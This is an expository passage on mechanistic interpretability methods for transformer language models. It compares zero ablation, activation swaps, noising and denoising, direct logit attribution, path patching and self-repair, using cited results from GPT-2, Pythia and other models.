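*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on a single scale. It uses pairs of prompts with opposite answers, here a true statement and its false twin. The component's own activation is +1, its activation on the twin is −1, and the midpoint is 0. Replacing the activation with the twin's is a full swap, while the position of setting it to zero or to an average depends on the activation values.

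Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement, and we rescale activations so that this value becomes 1 and the value on the false twin becomes −1. A full swap then moves the neuron from 1 to −1. If the original activation on the false twin is 1, zero ablation moves the neuron to −2 on this scale, well beyond a full swap. If it is −1, zero ablation moves the neuron to −0.5, short of a full swap. Zeroing the same neuron is a drastic edit on one prompt and a moderate edit on another, and an average over prompts mixes the two.

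Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models on judging statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping a single neuron's activation for its value on the twin statement cut the model's margin in favour of the right verdict, summed over true and false statements, from 7.78 to 3.67. The contributions of most of the later components they examined changed roughly linearly with the size of the edit between −1 and +1, where +1 is a full swap, and the response levelled off beyond that. A zero ablation that changes an activation by more than a full swap is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a smaller, natural change.

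Tests of necessity still depend less on the choice of replacement value than some other tests do. When *Through the Looking Glass* switched between zeros, averages and resampled values, its measure of necessity changed by 7 points, while its measure of whether the same components could produce the prediction on their own changed by 30. The choice of replacement also affects how well the approximations from the previous section appear to work. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that did well when judged by swaps did much worse when judged by zero ablation.

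### Swapping and zeroing the same component

Guo and colleagues measure how much the effect of removing a component depends on what replaces it. They divide a model into its attention and MLP blocks (24 in GPT-2 small) and edit one block's output at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. For each prompt, the swap run replaces this output with the block's output on a donor prompt, and the zero run replaces it with zeros. The output measure Y is the logit difference.

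They then calculate two indices:

ST_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

ST_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var(Y))

Each index is the average squared change in the output that the edit causes, divided by 2 Var(Y), where Var(Y) is the variance of the unedited output across prompts. The outputs for two unrelated prompts have an average squared difference of 2 Var(Y), so an index of 1 means that the edit changes the output as much as switching to an unrelated prompt would. The indices adapt a statistical method, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, that measures how much of the variation in an output involves each input. The difference δ = ST_swap − ST_zero is positive when swapping in an activation from another prompt changes the output more than zeros do, and negative when zeros change it more.

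They applied this to GPT-2 small and to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model about twelve times as large, using 500 prompt pairs for each of three tasks: factual recall, the task with two names, and induction, in which the model continues a repeated sequence.

On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block ranked 1st of 24 by swap index, 9th by zero ablation, 11th by direct logit attribution (which counts only what a component's output adds directly to the answer), and 13th by AtP* (a refined form of attribution patching). Its swap index was 2.31 times its zero index, and δ was 0.103. GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Yahoo" after the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP block's output on this prompt with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from 1st place to 95th.

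The methods agreed much better on the task with two names. The swap index ranked the attention block in layer 9 (counting from 0) highest, and direct logit attribution and AtP* also ranked it near the top. The first MLP block had a δ of −0.122 on this task, and swapping its output largely preserved the prediction of the right name.

Guo and colleagues read these results as evidence of two roles. A block with a positive δ carries content, so another prompt's content misleads the model. A block with a negative δ provides supporting computation that the later layers need whatever the prompt is about. To find out which content the first MLP block carries, they chose donors that shared either the subject or the relation (the kind of fact, such as "is a citizen of") with the original prompt. The block's swap index was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when the subject was the same and 0.081 when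 the relation was the same. The block therefore mostly carries the relation. For the attention block in layer 9, sharing the subject had the larger effect, lowering the index from 0.067 to 0.014.

Another experiment helps explain why direct logit attribution ranked the first MLP block low. Guo and colleagues swapped the block's output, then reset the late layers to their clean outputs, which undid 82% of the disturbance. Most of the block's effect passes through those layers, so a score that counts only direct contributions leaves it out.

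### What the swap-to-zero comparison supports

The ratio of 2.31 is close to the 2 expected if the model responds linearly and the block's output averages zero. Zeroing a block removes its content, while a swap also adds another prompt's content, which doubles the variance. Guo and colleagues' mathematical model implies this, and in their simulations a component with no constant part had a swap index of 1.035 and a zero index of 0.501. A ratio near 2 therefore shows that the block's output varies from prompt to prompt around an average with little effect, not that wrong content is unusually harmful. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first MLP block's ratio was 5.37, which a linear response cannot explain, so the division into content and support probably does not hold there.

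The contrast between 9th and 1st place is probably due more to how the scores summarise changes than to the choice between zeros and swaps. The swap index squares each change, but in a test of pruning, Guo and colleagues ranked blocks under zero ablation by the average signed drop in the logit difference, which lets prompts where a block helps cancel prompts where it hurts. In their published numbers, the first MLP block has a swap index of 0.181, 2.31 times its zero index, which implies a zero index of about 0.078. The next-highest swap index is 0.044, and no block's zero index exceeds its swap index by more than 0.007, so no other block's zero index is above about 0.051. The first MLP block therefore also ranks first under zero ablation when changes are squared, as it does under mean ablation, at 0.103 against 0.027 for the runner-up.

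The donors are also only loosely matched. Guo and colleagues pick each donor from the ten prompts with the most similar logit difference and the most similar direct contributions from each layer, but they do not match the wording. The Yahoo and Cologne prompts share neither subject nor relation. Random donors gave the first MLP block an index of 0.202, and donors from the task with two names gave 0.196, both close to the 0.181 from matched donors. In practice, the swap test resembles resample ablation. It shows that the block's output has to suit the prompt, but only the experiment with shared subjects and relations shows what information the output contains.

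Swaps can also break the model. Guo and colleagues treat an index above 1 as a warning sign, and found one in 3 of the 72 combinations of block and task in GPT-2 small. In one induction prompt, swapping the first MLP block moved the right word from 1st place to 3,408th, which looks more like a general failure than a change of content.

All these results concern edits at the last token of prompts with one-word answers. The first MLP block may do something else at earlier positions, such as those in the subject's name. Guo and colleagues tie each role to a task, a set of donors and an output measure, and describe their comparison as "not a universal causal-necessity claim".

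### Patching, ablation or both?

In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda advised researchers to use activation patching instead of ablation in most situations, because patching targets a chosen piece of information and tends to keep the model closer to its normal states. Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping matched words in the prompt for similar reasons. In 2026, Guo and colleagues argued for running both a swap and a zero ablation on the same component, because the difference between the results is informative.

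Patching can miss a component that the model needs, so it helps to zero components as well. Suppose Y = A × K, where A carries the answer and K is 1 in both the clean and corrupted runs. Replacing K's clean value with its corrupted value changes nothing, because the two are the same, but zeroing K reduces Y to 0. The model needs K, but K does not help distinguish the two prompts. An experimenter who only zeroed K might mistake it for part of the mechanism that selects the answer.

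The first MLP block in GPT-2 is a likely example of the second mistake. Zhang and Nanda set aside its large patching effects on factual recall because it strongly influences the model's output whatever the task. A large effect from removing it is therefore weak evidence that it has a specific role in factual recall. Guo and colleagues' test with shared relations is more specific, because the damage shrinks when the donor prompt asks for the same kind of fact.

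Swapping in a head's output from a matched prompt is a stronger test of whether the head carries a particular piece of information than zero or mean ablation. The swap can miss support that the head provides equally on both prompts, and adding a zero or mean ablation guards against this. When matched prompts can't be constructed, replacing the output with its mean or the best constant is safer than replacing it with zeros, unless the plan is to delete the component.

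## What does restoring a component show that removing it does not?

Removing a component from an intact run tests whether it is necessary. Denoising starts from a run that has already failed and tests whether restoring one component brings the behaviour back. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save each component's activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
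3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one component's activation with its saved clean value. All later components recompute their outputs from what they now receive.

The score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes.

Denoising sounds like noising in reverse, but the two experiments put the component in different surroundings. In the three example circuits, write Y(A, B) for the output at given values of A and B, where 1 is clean and 0 is corrupted. Then

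noising score of A = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

denoising score of A = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0).

B is clean throughout the noising experiment and corrupted throughout the denoising experiment, so the two experiments share no run. Denoising A amounts to corrupting every route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses A and measuring how much of the behaviour survives.

### Noising finds ANDs and denoising finds ORs

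| Score for A | AND | OR | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Denoising | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Noising minus denoising | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, restoring A has no effect because B is still off. In the OR circuit, restoring A recovers the output because one input is enough. B has the same scores as A, and C scores 1 in both directions in all three circuits. Noising therefore finds both inputs of an AND and misses both inputs of an OR, while denoising does the opposite. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that neither direction is better in general, and that an experimenter who uses only one will miss a predictable kind of component.

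Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the noising score always equals the denoising score plus an interaction term. For A in the example circuits, the term is

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0),

which gives the last row of the table. In a real model, B stands for everything that carries information around the component. The term is positive when the rest of the model amplifies the component's effect, as in AND, and negative when the rest can stand in for it, as in OR. Its size depends on how far the component's output differs between the two prompts, how far the rest of the model's activity differs, and how sharply the output curves between them. If the output is a plain sum of the two, the term is zero.

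The two directions should therefore agree when the prompts are nearly identical. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this when they ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by each score. When the corrupted prompt only changed a word from singular to plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the task with two names, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation on that task fell to 0.15.

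In GPT-2 small, the heads that detect that a name has occurred twice behave much like an input to an AND. Their output matters only while certain other heads are active, so their denoising scores are close to zero. A search that relied on denoising would probably miss them, even though the model cannot distinguish giver from recipient without detecting which name is repeated.

Artificial test models can hide this problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because they know exactly how these models work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction term in 129 such models and found that it was effectively zero for every component in 99 of them. Noising and denoising give the same result in those 99 models, but this is little evidence that they would agree in trained models.

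### Why denoising finds a cross-section

In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, noising flagged the attention head that copies "Nobel", the neuron that raises the logit of "Prize", and the vectors of both words. Denoising flags only the neuron. With two random words as the corrupted prompt, the four restorations work as follows:

- **The vector for "Nobel".** The head copies it to the second position, but the neuron also needs "Peace", and a random word is there instead.
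- **The head's output.** The neuron again receives "Nobel" without "Peace".
- **The vector for "Peace".** The neuron receives "Peace" without "Nobel".
- **The neuron's activation.** The saved value comes from a run in which both words were present, so the neuron raises the logit of "Prize" even though neither word is in the prompt.

Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back because its clean activation contains the results of all the earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that restoring a late component can bring the behaviour back without restoring the earlier components it depends on. A successful restoration therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, which is a set of components that, at some stage of the computation, together carry all the information from the prompt that the answer needs. The neuron is one cross-section, the head's output and the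 vector for "Peace" together form another, and the two word vectors form a third.

The same difference appears when experimenters patch single connections. In the Nobel circuit, denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the behaviour. These two connections form a cut through the circuit. The connection from the head to the neuron recovers without being patched, because the head computes its output from a clean input. When experimenters noise everything else instead, they have to leave all three connections clean to preserve the behaviour, so noising identifies the full circuit.

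So a high denoising score for a late component is weak evidence about where the model computes the answer. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the last position after the final layer gives a score of 1 on any task, because it copies the finished answer. The score becomes informative when the restored component is a small part of the model and the experimenter knows which earlier restorations failed.

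### What the two labels leave out

The labels "necessary" and "sufficient" are useful, but each is a claim about one pair of inputs, one site in the model and one background.

Whether a head counts as sufficient can depend on the corrupted prompt. If the corrupted version of "Nobel Peace" keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head's output brings back "Prize", because the neuron already receives "Peace" from the prompt. The same head is insufficient under the other corruption, even though the model and the clean prompt are the same. The result also depends on the position restored, because the head's output at "Peace" carries the word "Nobel" to the neuron. Restoring its output at any other position would do nothing.

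The background matters most for claims of sufficiency, because the rest of the model is still running. The denoised neuron in the Nobel circuit needs the final layers to turn its output into a prediction. In a trained model, it would also rely on whatever general processing of English the two prompts share. Calling a component "sufficient" here means that restoring it alone closes the gap between these two runs, not that it could produce the behaviour without the rest of the model.

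A component can be necessary without being sufficient, like A in the AND circuit, or sufficient without being necessary, like A in the OR circuit. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a sufficient but unnecessary component in a trained transformer. Restoring clean inputs to the second layer's attention block (its keys and values, which determine what it can look up and copy) brought accuracy on a copying task back to the level of the clean run. But the model doesn't need that block for the task, because the first layer's attention has already written the answer into the residual stream.

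The earlier proof in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that a component can also be sufficient without being necessary when the components' contributions simply add. In its simplest version, two components each contribute 1 on the clean prompt and −1/2 on the corrupted one, and the model answers "yes" if the total is positive. The totals are 2 and −1. Restoring one component in the corrupted run gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which flips the answer back to "yes", so each component counts as sufficient. Corrupting one component in the clean run also gives 1/2, which leaves the answer at "yes", so neither component counts as necessary.

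If we measure the total instead of the answer, each component scores exactly 1/2 whether we remove it or restore it, as in the ADD circuit. The apparent redundancy comes from the threshold at zero. A claim that a component is sufficient but not necessary is therefore easier to interpret if it comes with the continuous scores as well as the number of answers that flipped.

### The corrupted prompt decides what the experiment traces

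Patching traces only the differences between the two prompts, so Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the John and Mary prompt and what each one traces. The table gives the names in the order they appear.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John, Alice, John | the recipient's name | where the model represents the names themselves |
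| John, Mary, Mary | giver and recipient swap roles | the recipient's name and position |
| Mary, John, Mary | the roles and the order of the first two names | the recipient's name but not their position |
| John, Mary, Alice | the giver is a third person | whether any name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | all the names | all the components that handle the names |

Even with the last prompt, patching will not find the components that detect the grammar or detect that a name should come next, because both are the same in the original prompt.

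Zhang and Nanda measured how much this choice matters in GPT-2 small, where three heads do most of the copying of the recipient's name. When the corrupted prompt changed only the second mention of the giver, denoising with the logit difference detected one of the three heads. When it changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method they tried detected all three.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a hypothesis. Denoising tends to find too few components and noising too many, and a small change reduces both problems. In the Nobel circuit, when only "Nobel" changes, restoring the head is enough, and noising no longer identifies the vector for "Peace" as important.

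### When damage looks like recovery

The logit difference also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, so denoising can give a positive score to a patch that only damages the model. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of John and Mary and moves the logit difference from 3.5 to −3.5. A patch that stopped the model from telling the names apart would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.5, even if it carried no information about Mary.

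Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the two answers separately. A rise in the logit of "Mary" is better evidence of recovery than a fall in the logit of "John", which is ambiguous because some components might legitimately work by suppressing the wrong name. Another safeguard is to use a corrupted prompt that favours neither answer, such as the one with Alice, Bob and Charlie. The difference between "Mary" and "John" should then start near 0, so general damage can't raise it much. Noising has the opposite problem, since damage lowers the score and makes a component look necessary.

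### Causal tracing with random noise

Causal tracing, an early and influential form of denoising, needs no second prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find where GPT-style models store facts. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they added random Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's words, so that the model no longer predicted the answer. They then restored the clean activations of groups of MLP blocks and checked whether the model predicted the answer again.

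Corrupting a prompt with random noise is convenient because nobody has to write a matched prompt, but the noise also disrupts the model's normal workings. Zhang and Nanda found that this can make a restoration fail when it would otherwise work. On the task with two names, certain heads direct the attention of the heads that copy the recipient's name. Restoring these directing heads recovered the whole logit difference (a score of 1.04) when the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence with a name swapped, but only about half of it (0.49) when the corruption was random noise. The noise also reached the copying heads by other routes, so restoring one input was not enough.

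The results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than the original experiments used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore. In 2024 they described causal tracing as little used, but some papers still confusingly use the name for any denoising experiment.

### Reporting both directions

According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising is more common than denoising for scoring components in language models, even though software makes it easy to run both. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library offers noising, denoising and zero ablation as settings of one function, but the published experiments use only noising. Scoring all 64 attention and MLP blocks of one model in one direction took about 30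 minutes for a single pair of answers, so running the second direction would add substantial time. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many published circuits fail strict tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for every block. The model is a transformer that estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, from brightness measurements and an image. The corrupted run keeps the brightness measurements but uses another galaxy's image. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, is 0.931 in the clean run and −0.127 in the corrupted run.

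The first of the 12 blocks is both necessary and sufficient on this test. Corrupting its contribution removes 98.7% of the gap in accuracy, and restoring it closes 99.99%. The later blocks score very differently in the two directions:

| Block | Share of the gap removed by noising | Share restored by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.539 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.433 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.162 |

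Part of the reason the lower rows look like an OR, in which the later blocks duplicate one another's work, is that R² depends on squared errors. Suppose the wrong image changes the prediction, a block carries a share p of that change, and the blocks' contributions add. If the change is unrelated to the model's ordinary errors, noising the block removes p² of the gap, while denoising it restores 1 − (1 − p)². A block with a 10% share would score 0.01 when noised and 0.19 when denoised, even without redundancy.

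This arithmetic accounts for block 6 almost exactly, since a noising score of 0.007 implies a denoising score of about 0.16. For block 3 it gives about 0.23, but the experiment found 0.433, so block 3's effect does depend on the state of the rest of the model. Measuring the change in the prediction instead of its squared error would separate the two explanations more directly.

Even the restored share of 0.539 for block 2 is less impressive than it sounds, because the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is large: a wrong image is much worse than no image. A version of the model that uses only the brightness measurements reaches an R² of 0.869, and restoring any single later block leaves R² below that. Noising block 2 lowers R² only from 0.931 to 0.892, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this loss equals 62% of the benefit that images bring. The block's apparent importance therefore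 depends on whether the comparison is with a misleading image or with no image.

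## Why can a component write strongly to the output and yet hardly matter when removed?

Noising and denoising both let later components respond to an edit, so their scores combine a component's direct effect on the output with its effects through later components. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect. It scores every component from a single clean run, but its scores often disagree with the results of removal. For example, a head can add a lot to the correct answer's logit even though removing it barely hurts the model's performance.

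### A component's share of the logit

A token's logit is the final total, r = e + h₁ + … + hₙ, multiplied by that token's list of numbers in the unembedding matrix, its unembedding direction. Let u be the direction for "Mary" minus the direction for "John". Apart from some fixed constants, the logit difference is

Y = u · r / S,

where S is the number that layer normalisation divides by, which is proportional to the length of r. Because r is a sum, Y is too:

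Y = u · e / S + u · h₁ / S + … + u · hₙ / S.

The term u · hᵢ / S is the direct effect of component i. If the dot product of u and a head's output is 6, and S is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5.

Experimenters usually hold S at its clean-run value. The terms then add up to the clean logit difference, but they predict the result of an edit only approximately, because the edit also changes S.

Only outputs at the last position directly affect the prediction of the next word. A component at an earlier position has a direct effect of 0, because an attention head must first carry its information to the last position.

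### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the effects using Pearl's do-operator, where do(Z = z′) means overwriting component Z with the value z′. Let z be its clean value, m the clean values of all the other components, and m′ the values they take in response to the edit. Written as losses, the three effects are:

total effect = Y(clean) − Y(do(Z = z′))

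direct effect = Y(clean) − Y(do(Z = z′, M = m))

indirect effect = Y(clean) − Y(do(Z = z, M = m′))

Ordinary removal measures the total effect. The direct effect is the change in Y when Z changes and everything else stays at its clean value. The indirect effect is the change in Y when Z stays clean and everything else behaves as if Z had changed. In a transformer, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect as long as S is fixed, because Y is a sum of the components' terms.

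In the AND, OR and ADD circuits, only C writes to the output. Changing A while C keeps its clean value does not change Y, so A's direct effect is 0 in all three circuits. B's is also 0, and C's is 1. A's total effect is its noising score (1 in AND, 0 in OR and 1/2 in ADD), and all of it is indirect. Direct logit attribution therefore gives the same scores for all three circuits and assigns no importance to A.

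McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. Removing early layers had large total effects, even though those layers had almost no direct effect, while nearly all of the last layers' effect was direct. Similarly, most of the effect of GPT-2 small's first MLP block on factual recall passes through late layers.

### Tracing routes with path patching

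Path patching can show which later components an indirect effect passes through. Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the answer in the task with two names. For a given head and a chosen set of receivers, the method has three steps:

1. Save the head's activation on a prompt with three unrelated names.
2. Run the original prompt, but let only the receivers get the saved activation. It may reach them through the residual stream and through MLP blocks, but not through other attention heads.
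3. Recompute everything after the receivers as usual.

With the output logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. The number before the point is the layer and the number after it is the head, both counted from 0. These three heads copy the recipient's name, and Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead caused a large rise.

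They then used the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend, as the receivers. This revealed four earlier heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. A head that works only this way has no direct effect, so direct logit attribution would miss it.

"Direct" means slightly different things in the two methods. Wang and colleagues' path patching counts routes through MLP blocks as direct, while direct logit attribution excludes them. If a head causes a late MLP block to raise the correct name's logit, only path patching includes that increase in the head's direct effect.

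### When removal costs less than the direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when an experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. The unrelated output adds almost nothing to this answer's logit, so the direct effect changes by −0.5, and self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The head's total effect of 0.2 is the sum of a direct effect of 0.5 and an indirect effect of −0.3, so self-repair is an indirect effect that opposes the direct one.

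Rushing and Nanda tested this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. They replaced the output of one head at a time and recorded the logit of the correct next token. For many heads, that logit fell by less on average than the head's direct effect. This was true even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention heads or MLP blocks that could respond.

In several other models, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The repair was rarely complete, and its size differed a lot between heads.

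The amount of repair also varied from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the repair was negligible on some tokens and larger than the direct effect on others, where removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For other heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the loss on removal. An average of 0.3 can therefore include tokens with no repair and tokens where the repair exceeds the direct effect, so a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" does not fit the data.

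Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair rarely hides the most important components, because a few components have far larger effects than the rest. Partial repair can still push borderline components above or below a cut-off.

### Repair by normalisation alone

Layer normalisation explains how a head in the last layer can show self-repair. Removing the head changes the final total from r to r + Δh and the scale from S to S′. If Y is the right answer's logit in the clean run and Δd = u · Δh / S is the change in the head's direct effect, the new logit is

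u · (r + Δh) / S′ = (S/S′)(Y + Δd).

Subtracting Y gives the change:

ΔY = (S/S′ − 1)Y + (S/S′)Δd.

If the removal shortens the residual stream, S/S′ is above 1 and the first term amplifies everything the other components have written. For example, with a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31, so the rescaling makes up for 0.19 of the 0.5 direct effect. With a ratio of 1.06, the logit would rise to 10.07, even though the removed head had a positive direct effect on it.

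Removing a component tends to shorten the residual stream vector because components often write in similar directions, and the replacement output is unlikely to point the same way. Rushing and Nanda tested this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it wrote most strongly to the answer. Removal shortened the stream on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

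They suggest that normalisation may account for around 30% of self-repair, but they measured normalisation's repair as a share of the head's direct effect. If the direct effect is 0.5 and self-repair is 0.3, a 30% share is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair. They also limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they treat the result as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

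This kind of repair does not restore the information the head supplied, because rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor and so cannot change which word the model ranks first. The size of the repair depends on the output measure. Rescaling by 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56. Experimenters can exclude this effect by holding the scale at its clean value during the ablation.

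### Components that push against the right answer

In the task with two names, heads 10.7 and 11.10 have negative direct effects, meaning they lower the logit of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text to find out why it does this. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word "war" more likely.

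McDougall and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting everything the head did except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. On ordinary text the head improves predictions, partly by making the model less overconfident. In the task with two names, the right answer has already appeared in the text, so the head suppresses it.

A negative direct effect on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence that a component is harmful or faulty. Leaving out components with negative effects also makes a partial circuit look better than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the negative ones may appear to recover the model's whole performance.

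Copy suppression also causes self-repair. When an experimenter removes the name movers, the model predicts the name less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation.

### Backup heads

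Some of the remaining repair came from backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues had found in the same task. These heads contribute little in the clean run but start copying the recipient's name when the main name movers are missing. They respond in the opposite way to the negative heads:

| Head type | Name movers present | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | attend to the name and lower its logit | attend to it less and lower its logit less |
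| Backup | attend to the name little | attend to it more and raise its logit |

Both responses increase the logit difference. In the table, the name movers' own output controls where the later heads attend, so neither type needs a mechanism for detecting damage.

The name "backup" is a little misleading outside this task, because Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names on ordinary text when no head has been removed. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that stops the others. Removing that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the job. This may not hold for all kinds of head. Heads that continue repeated sequences, for example, do not seem to have replacements, although Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal.

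### Cancelled or replaced?

In the Hydra effect, described by McGrath and colleagues, one attention layer compensates for the removal of another. On 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they removed each layer in turn by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then measured how every later layer's direct effect changed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP blocks that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less.

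In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so training with parts missing cannot be the only explanation for self-repair.

A simple model shows why a low removal score is not enough to determine which response occurred. Suppose a component writes x = 1 to the output and a later component adds f, so y = x + f.

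- With erasure, f = −x. The output is 0 whether or not x is present.
- With backup, f = 0 when x = 1, and f = 1 when x is missing. The output is always 1.

In both cases x has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0. But in the clean run, x supplies the whole answer in the backup version, while f cancels x's contribution in the erasure version. The direct effect of f in that run distinguishes the two, since it is 0 with backup and −1 with erasure.

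A component's direct effect is what it writes to the output in the normal run, excluding how later components respond to it. Its removal effect is what the model loses after the rest of the network has responded to the removal. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and a removal effect of 0.2, the difference of 0.3 could arise in two ways. Backup components may supply the 0.3 when the head is removed, in which case the head normally provides the full 0.5 and the removal effect understates its role. Or other components may cancel 0.3 of the head's contribution in the normal run, in which case its net contribution is 0.2 and the direct effect overstates it.

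Whether to use the direct effect or the removal effect also depends on the purpose. An experimenter studying which components produce an answer in the intact model needs the direct effects and the responses of later components. Someone who plans to delete a head to stop a behaviour needs the removal effect, because the components that replace the head will be active once it is deleted.

### How well do these findings hold in newer models?

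Several studies from 2026 suggest that self-repair is common in newer models, but that its size and mechanism vary. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of it comes from the weakening of opposition already present in the clean run. On their true-or-false task, they selected later components whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". Editing the main neurons behind the verdict could affect 81 of these components. Of those, 52 opposed the neurons' signal, and their opposition faded as the signal weakened. Another 16 reinforced the signal.

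Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because the edits were different. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, while reversing a signal may not. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one kind of judgement, at one position in the prompt, and selected components by the words in their weights, so their proportions may not hold for other behaviours.

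Components also oppose each other on ordinary text, outside any particular task. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of such text. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and missing from GPT-2 and Phi.

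Studies based on GPT-2 may therefore underestimate how much of a layer's output the next layer undoes. But the experiment compared whole output vectors, not their projections onto an answer's direction, so it does not show how much of any logit the next layer cancels.

Model size also affects repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split repair into weaker copy suppression, changes in other components, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten heads that contributed most to copying the right name triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression, 0.51 from other components and the rest from normalisation.

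They then removed roughly equal direct contributions from Pythia models of six sizes. In another run, they held the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their clean outputs so that those heads could not respond to the removal.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired | Fall with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
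| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 to 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

For the 6.9B model, holding only the backup heads at their clean outputs gives the lower blocked figure, and holding both kinds gives the higher one.

The three smaller models ended up with a slightly larger logit difference than before the damage, while in the three larger ones it fell by more than half of the amount the experimenters removed. One reason is that the small models have more copy suppression to release. It lowered the clean logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot in their middle layers and later heads correct the excess.

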